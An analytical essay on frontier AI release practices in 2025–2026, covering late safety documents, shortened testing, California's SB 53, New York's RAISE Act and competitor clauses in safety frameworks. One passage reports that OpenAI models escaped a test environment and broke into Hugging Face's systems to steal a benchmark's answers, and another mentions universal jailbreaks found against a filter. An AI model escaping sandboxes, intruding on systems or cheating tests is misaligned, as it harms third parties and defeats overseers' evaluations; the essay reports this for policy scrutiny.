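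### Ten launches and their documents

The table gives dates for ten releases between January and August 2025, counting each release from the first day customers could use the model. It includes the launches that drew complaints and several that did not, so it cannot show how common late documents were across the industry.

| Release | Launch | First safety document | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
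| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 24 February | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 27 February | 0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April (fuller version 28 April) | 22 (34) |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | – |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | 16 April | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | 0 |
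| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT agent | 17 July | 17 July | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August | 7 August | 0 |

Six of the ten releases had a document on launch day. OpenAI published four cards on time, including the *GPT-4.5 System Card* and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), but one card was late and another was missing. A card can also be on time but lack detail. AI safety researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, its open-weight model of April 2025, as short and thin.

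### Google's "experimental" model

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said a model card would follow with the production version and described this release as "experimental", meant to reach a limited audience and collect feedback. Google had used much the same word for Bard in 2023. As TIME pointed out, Google had already opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

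The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had only a brief section on safety tests and promised to report soon on dangerous abilities. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote him suggesting that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to withhold results until the model's full release. On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results for hacking and other dangerous abilities.

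The expanded card makes Bankston's first explanation plausible for some of the tests. Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of Google's capability thresholds. By that reasoning, the company didn't need new results on dangerous abilities before launching. The card doesn't give dates for those tests, and Google maintains that it completed other safety checks before the release.

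Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" on 29 August in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter came from PauseAI UK, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, name the government agencies and outside testers involved with each model, and say when each did its testing.

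Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, too late for the institute's testing to influence the launch.

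The parliamentarians were right about deployment, since an "experimental" label makes no difference to someone misusing a model. Their claim that Google broke its Seoul commitments is harder to prove. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued persuasively that Google's own boasts about the model's performance brought it within the scope of the company's pledges, but the Seoul text set no deadline for reports and called for outside evaluation only "as appropriate". The letter also doesn't show that Google behaved worse than other developers. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

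### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Two days later, it released a system card with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better on many benchmarks. There is some logic in exempting a weaker model, because if the strongest model cannot give dangerous help, a weaker one probably can't either. The White House pledge that OpenAI signed also covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

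But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at particular tasks, and OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 for programming. OpenAI also said it was more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in testing, though below the level that would have stopped its release. Without a system card, outsiders could not see whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. A month later OpenAI offered it to ChatGPT's paying subscribers and gave a smaller version to all users, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. OpenAI had narrowed its norm of documenting models by exempting a widely used model that was not its best.

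xAI gave no reason at all for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Musk's presentation, which Axios described in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), included the boast that the model was "smarter than almost all graduate students". xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous abilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic and so an employee of a competitor, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

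Some of the results would have been useful in July. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the web version scored 71% on a test of practical virology problems, where human experts score 22.1%. The version sold to businesses scored 47% on a test of finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI ran these tests with its safeguards removed. The card describes the product on sale in August, which had filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. But it doesn't give the date xAI added them, so readers can't tell how well protected the model was in its first six weeks.

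Grok 4 is poor evidence of decline, because publishing a model card six weeks late was still an improvement for xAI. The company had released earlier models without publishing safety tests, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a highly critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Grok 4 card, published in August, as xAI's first.

### Days instead of months

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's testing time in 2025 comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before the release of o3. Eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to a summary in *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They would normally have expected several months, and GPT-4 had received six. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests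 in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

OpenAI still published the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* on launch day. This fits the earlier argument that companies will cut practices outsiders can't see before they cut visible ones. The card reported that neither model had reached the level OpenAI's framework classed as high for biological, chemical, hacking or self-improvement ability. If the testers were right, OpenAI based that conclusion on weaker evidence than it once would have required.

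*OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short blog summary of the Financial Times article, records a second complaint, that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that it tested "near final" models, which partly concedes the point. How much this matters depends on what changes after testing. If the company only trains the model to refuse more requests, testing the earlier version may be more demanding, because it has fewer safeguards. If the model also becomes more capable, as GPT-4 did after the Alignment Research Center tested it, the results can make the released model look safer than it is.

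OpenAI also said it relied on automated tools. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The same day, OpenAI published a revised safety framework that included a competitor clause.

### Whether less time could be enough

Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. Once OpenAI has a set of harmful requests, software can send them to each new model and score the answers. Automation saves less time when a biologist has to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, or when a bad result means retraining the model. It also doesn't explain why the testers complained that a few days was too little, since that might have been enough time if software had taken over most of their work.

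OpenAI had also been testing o3 for longer than a few days. It evaluated an early version before launching deep research on 2 February, then had ten weeks of public use to learn from before it released o3 itself. Comparing only the final round with GPT-4's entire six months of testing therefore exaggerates the decline. Still, outside testers who see a model only in the final round get no extra time from the company's internal work.

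Developers might not need to repeat every test if successive models differ only slightly, and Google formalized this idea. It sets a warning level well below each capability threshold. If a model stays under the warning level, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will reach the threshold. It therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, rather than fully testing every model.

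Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why this method is sensible and why it is risky. Google's May update of the model solved 22 of the 48 tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 21 for the March version. Repeating every test for such a small change would have achieved little. But the March version had reached the warning level for one of Google's hacking thresholds. The model did not reach the threshold itself, so Google's assumption held, but with a smaller safety margin. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. It published the warning more than a month after the public began using the model.

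These arguments explain why a shorter test might be adequate, but they don't establish why OpenAI shortened its tests. If better methods were the main reason, testers would finish early and the company could bring the launch forward. The people who spoke to the Financial Times described something much closer to what would happen if rivalry were the main reason, with the company choosing a launch date and testers having to fit their work in before it.

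### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic faced the same rivals and, at least once, delayed a launch for testing. The Bloomberg Businessweek article *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of the company's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help someone make biological weapons. At the time, Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models.

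Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They worked in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to stay up all night and finish in 72 hours. "If you do that, you will not do a good job," Amodei recalls telling them. They took almost a week and concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. The company released it slightly late, and Amodei called the delay "painful".

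Much of this account comes from Amodei himself, and it makes Anthropic look good, since the company sells itself on safety. The delay was short. By April Anthropic was on course for $2 billion in annual revenue, or about $38 million a week, and a few days' wait would have lost only a small part of that. The alarm came just days before the planned launch, which suggests the schedule was not relaxed. Even so, this is a clear case of a company moving a release date for a safety test within a month of DeepSeek's success. Amodei knew about R1 and had argued in a January essay that it showed the need for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

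Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, was a more demanding test of Anthropic's policy. In *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo (2025) reported for TIME that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it could not rule that out, so it applied them. They included stronger protection against theft of the model and against attempts to extract instructions for weapons.

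Bloomberg Businessweek had reported three days earlier that Anthropic was already strengthening its defences because it expected to need them soon. This preparation let the company keep its promise without holding back a finished model for months while rivals went ahead. Opus 4 shows that Anthropic was willing to adopt stronger safeguards under competitive pressure, but not how long it would have waited if those safeguards hadn't been ready.

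### DeepSeek's share of the blame

Deep research is the most likely case of DeepSeek's launch affecting a release norm. It came out six days after Altman promised to bring releases forward, and OpenAI explained the missing system card only after the launch, so the launch may have been moved up before the card was ready. But OpenAI must have been building the tool before R1 appeared, and it hadn't previously announced a release date, so we can't tell whether the date changed. Any effect had ended by 27 February, a month after Altman's post, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and its system card together.

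Google's delay in the spring is harder to blame on DeepSeek, because R1 was no longer the strongest competitor. In the results Google published, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5% for R1. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3%, and xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored well above R1.

Reports on the testing of o3 differ on which competitors OpenAI had in mind. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who named Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM lists the same three. Investing.com mentions DeepSeek, apparently as background. OpenAI had begun to rush testing before R1 was released. It gave testers one week for GPT-4o in May 2024. In December 2024 it drew criticism for publishing a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one it had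 released.

Politics changed at the same time. Trump returned to office the week DeepSeek released R1, and soon cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that policies for growth should come before safety. A company that expected less regulation had less to lose from a late model card, whatever its rivals were doing. Speaking to Fortune about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the growing pressure to be first, but also mentioned concern among companies and some governments that safety procedures hold back innovation.

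Comparing companies by their exposure to DeepSeek provides little evidence of whether the shock mattered. DeepSeek's app competed most directly with ChatGPT, and OpenAI promised to speed up, whereas Anthropic concentrated more on business customers and delayed a launch. One would expect this if the shock mattered. But Anthropic also had a written policy for biological risks and a leader willing to apply it, and two companies are too few to separate these causes.

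DeepSeek probably accounts for some haste in the first weeks of 2025, and perhaps for the timing of deep research. Most of the late documents and shortened tests seem better explained by an already intense rivalry among American companies, helped by a government less interested in safety. Outside testing continued, though sometimes late. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still voluntarily sharing models with government testers in the United States and Britain in September. DeepSeek's influence may have been larger if Altman's promise changed the whole year's release schedule, including o3. OpenAI's internal launch plans from before and after 27 January would show whether it did, but the company has not published them.

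## Gemini 3, OpenAI's "code red" and the first disclosure laws

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it outscored ChatGPT on some industry benchmarks. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, the phrase Google's leaders had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He postponed advertising and other products so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*. ChatGPT still had far more users than Gemini, about 800 million a week, but Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI was spending cash quickly and counting on raising another $100 billion. Altman wrote in a memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

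### GPT-5.2's launch date

*OpenAI's Code Red*, a post on the blogging site Steemit and a weak source, claims that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the holidays and moved the launch to as early as 9 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week", as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. She said the company had been building the model for many months. Business customers had been trying it for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before Altman sent his memo.

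Both accounts could be right, since a company can have a working model in November and still decide in December to release it two weeks earlier. That would shorten the final stage, when testers examine the finished version and staff fix the problems they find. OpenAI's description of its testing gives little indication of whether this happened. Customers including Notion, Shopify and Zoom helped test the model's performance, which is different from testing for dangerous abilities. Simo said GPT-5.2 did better on nearly every safety measure, including its handling of self-harm, but better scores don't show how long the safety testers had.

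The evidence that a rival's launch hurried OpenAI is therefore weaker here than for the release of deep research, when Altman publicly promised to bring releases forward. The best-documented effect of the code red is that OpenAI delayed some other products.

### What the laws require

In September 2025, before the code red, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which made part of the documentation norm compulsory from January 2026. In the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

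SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a "transparency report" before or at release, and a system card counts as one. A small developer's report need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to $1 billion of damage.

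These large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This provision goes further than the law's others because it makes a company's own promises legally binding.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

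| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; justify any material change within 30 days | The same, but the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail" |
| Report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Report on a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
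| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Only the state attorneys general can sue for these penalties. The version of New York's act on the State Senate website also creates an office to administer the act, funded by the large developers. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

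Lawmakers weakened both acts. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. New York also cut its penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size barely affects the decision of a company that expects to gain from launching early.

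The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act has required leading developers to adopt a safety framework since August 2025, and Gallagher says the accompanying Code of Practice gives its signatories duties similar to the American ones. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a report in The Next Web that month.

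### What stays voluntary

The two American laws set no minimum testing period and don't require staged release. A company could test a model for two days, summarise the results honestly and release it to everyone at once, if its own framework allowed that. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but that involvement can be minimal. They also choose their own capability thresholds and the corresponding safeguards.

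Developers also have some say over when the reporting duty applies. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts. In February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, but Google's statements contradict this.

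SB 53 makes it harder to delay a model card by calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would struggle to argue that a free release to the general public was mainly an evaluation.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first alleged violation

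OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding. Within a week, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53.

The argument is that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its safety framework, which at the time was the Preparedness Framework. That framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research, when a model's cybersecurity ability is "High". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but apparently released it without those safeguards.

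OpenAI conceded much of the third step in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for such safeguards. It disputed the second step, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and a spokesperson said its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

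This defence is weak because OpenAI had no reliable test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also applied the protections against misuse without definitive proof that the model had High cybersecurity ability, because it couldn't rule that out, but left the autonomy safeguards off because it lacked evidence of autonomy. Yet the card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on hard hacking tasks. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy, which OpenAI hadn't defined precisely enough for anyone to prove, but the result makes it hard to assume the model lacked it.

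Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the framework. The Midas Project argued that even if OpenAI's reading was the intended one, the company should have corrected the wording before the launch. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant.

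No one has asked a court to rule on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California has announced no finding.

OpenAI's position soon became harder to defend for later models. In July 2026 the company disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now.

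Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Late amendments had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which the law defines mostly as death, injury or damage on a huge scale. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

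California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An investigator who can demand internal documents may deter a company more than a $1 million fine, because hurried testing is otherwise hard to detect.

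### Two sets of promises

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, promising to rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released between June and September, contain no such ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counts at least three violations of SB 53 this year. OpenAI says it is confident it complies, that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explains how its practices fit the regulations.

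This allegation concerns an important omission, and it is much easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can look for a rating in a card. OpenAI assessed Astra under the Preparedness Framework and gave it the highest rating for cybersecurity risk, but the Midas Project says the framework has no category for loss of control.

Anthropic also has two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher complains that the legal document defines levels of risk without binding Anthropic to any particular safeguard at each level, so the company could hardly fail to follow it. SB 53 encourages this vagueness because a company that describes its safeguards more precisely has more ways to break the law, and a cautious lawyer will advise it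 to promise less.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the law's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. That is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why a company should be free to put its firmest promises in the document that nobody can enforce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

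### Long cards and thin ones

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 5 February, ran to 212 pages, while OpenAI's card from the same day had far fewer words and benchmarks, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding*, a LessWrong review. Both satisfy SB 53's basic duty to publish a report, since the law requires only summaries.

But a card's length is a poor guide to how well the model was tested. OpenAI's shorter card includes figures that are more useful than extra benchmark charts would be. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system that was meant to block dangerous hacking requests. In one exercise they found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that got past the system on every sample request. In another they found 132 cases that the system should have blocked but didn't. Britain's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in only about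 ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other safeguards were strong enough to go ahead with the release, and promised to fix the gaps.

The card also discloses that the red-teamers worked with earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking in December to GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. Outside testers had complained in 2025 about being given earlier models, but SB 53 allows the practice as long as the company doesn't mislead anyone about it.

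### A floor for documentation

SB 53 sets a minimum standard, though Johnston remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The 23-day wait for deep research's card and the 42-day wait for Grok 4's would probably have been illegal if the law had applied in 2025, provided the models were above its computing threshold. A company that wants to match a rival's launch can no longer save time in California by publishing the card later, but it can still test less. The law may even make that more tempting, because testing is now one of the few parts of a release that a manager can shorten without missing a legal deadline.

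There is little evidence yet that the law has changed any company's conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both published documentation with the models they launched on the same day in February, under as much competitive pressure as either had faced, but they had usually published on time in 2025, before any law required it. Google and xAI, which published late that year, would be a better test.

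## Safety frameworks that depend on what competitors do

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but several companies have included a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards depend on what rivals do. They could therefore lower those safeguards without breaking their own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, counts thirteen published frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) compare a model's risks with those of competitors' models, either openly or by implication.

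### From an emergency exception to a general one

The idea dates from 2023, when METR developed the original proposal for these frameworks. METR suggested that a cautious developer might keep building stronger models if its rivals' work had become unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the proposal and later joined Anthropic, quotes this suggestion in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

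Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a narrow exception in a footnote, which the company broadened in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such exception, but the company added one in April 2025.

| Clause | When the company may lower its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
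| Anthropic, 2024 | When another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | When another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |

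Anthropic's 2023 exception was for a rogue developer, whereas the 2024 clause could apply to any careless competitor, even one that had not yet released anything. OpenAI set stricter conditions and was the only company to promise to remain safer than the competitor it was responding to.

Google DeepMind briefly had the broadest clause. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so the whole scheme, rather than one safeguard, could depend on competitors. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision that allowed it to reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

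Meta's definition of critical risk has a similar effect, because it covers a model only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models from different companies would count as a critical risk, since the catastrophe could occur with the other, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, which may include rivals' models.

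### The argument for the clauses

If two companies sell equally capable models and only one model refuses to help make a weapon, someone who wants that help will use the other. The careful company has paid for filters, irritated some legitimate customers and perhaps delayed a launch, yet the world is hardly safer. Its marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what already exists, is small even if the absolute risk is large. Anthropic and OpenAI both justified their clauses roughly this way. Neither mentioned the commercial cost of being stricter than a rival, but Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about that too.

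Other industries also measure risk against a baseline. A principle in European transport regulation, for instance, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. This prevents a newcomer from lowering the standard, whereas a competitor clause lets a company lower its own standard because a rival has done so. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

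### GovAI's three-step test

Before using a competitor clause, a company would have to determine whether the rival's model has passed the same capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same if the company lowered its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explained how to determine any of these.

Companies have trouble judging even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. A company knows much less about a competitor's model, and the competitor's published results may be selective, exaggerated or based on different tests. Assuming the worst about its own model leads a company to add safeguards, but assuming the worst about a rival's model permits it to remove them.

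Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer does to prevent misuse. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with different methods.

Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for it to stay the same: criminals must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. All three are doubtful, because a criminal may use the best-known chatbot, may lack the equipment to run an open-weight model, or may combine models with different strengths.

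The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the number of victims grows with the number of users, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers adds to the harm by relaxing its safeguards, whatever a smaller rival has done. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%. The two might also make each other more dangerous.

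If its errors were independent, a company that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would get all three right only 73% of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a company that wants to launch has a motive to err toward launching on every question.

The argument may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare it to a case in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could say that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold them all liable.

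### How small increases add up

Even accurate answers would not stop safeguards from gradually weakening. For example, suppose five developers' models together carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. A rule lets each developer relax a safeguard if this raises the total chance by no more than 5% of its current level. The first decision raises it only to 1.05%. Once all five developers have used the full allowance, the chance is 1.28%. After each has used it three times, the chance is 2.08%, more than double the original, even though every developer followed the rule.

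This happens because each company measures its increase from a level that the others have already raised. If they all measured from the original 1% and shared one allowance, the first decision would use it up. No company could enforce such an allowance on its competitors, so Williams and colleagues think the decline is more likely without a regulator or another body monitoring the total.

Safeguards could also fall suddenly after a single launch by a competitor. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 80. OpenAI could stop only 81 and still be more protective than the rival, but 19 dangerous requests would get through instead of one. Its promise not to raise overall risk meaningfully might rule out that change, but OpenAI would decide what counts as meaningful while under competitive pressure.

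### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In May 2025 Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with version 3.0, which contains no such commitment. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Futurism quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

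Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presented this as a collective-action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argued that if Anthropic paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

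In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become unworkable. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but couldn't show that it was dangerous either. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for future models. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that its highest standard of protection against theft by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

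Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever competitors did. The change affects safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strict requirements, with an exception in a footnote that let Anthropic lower them if rivals were careless. Now, as a general rule, Anthropic starts from weaker requirements and will raise them only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

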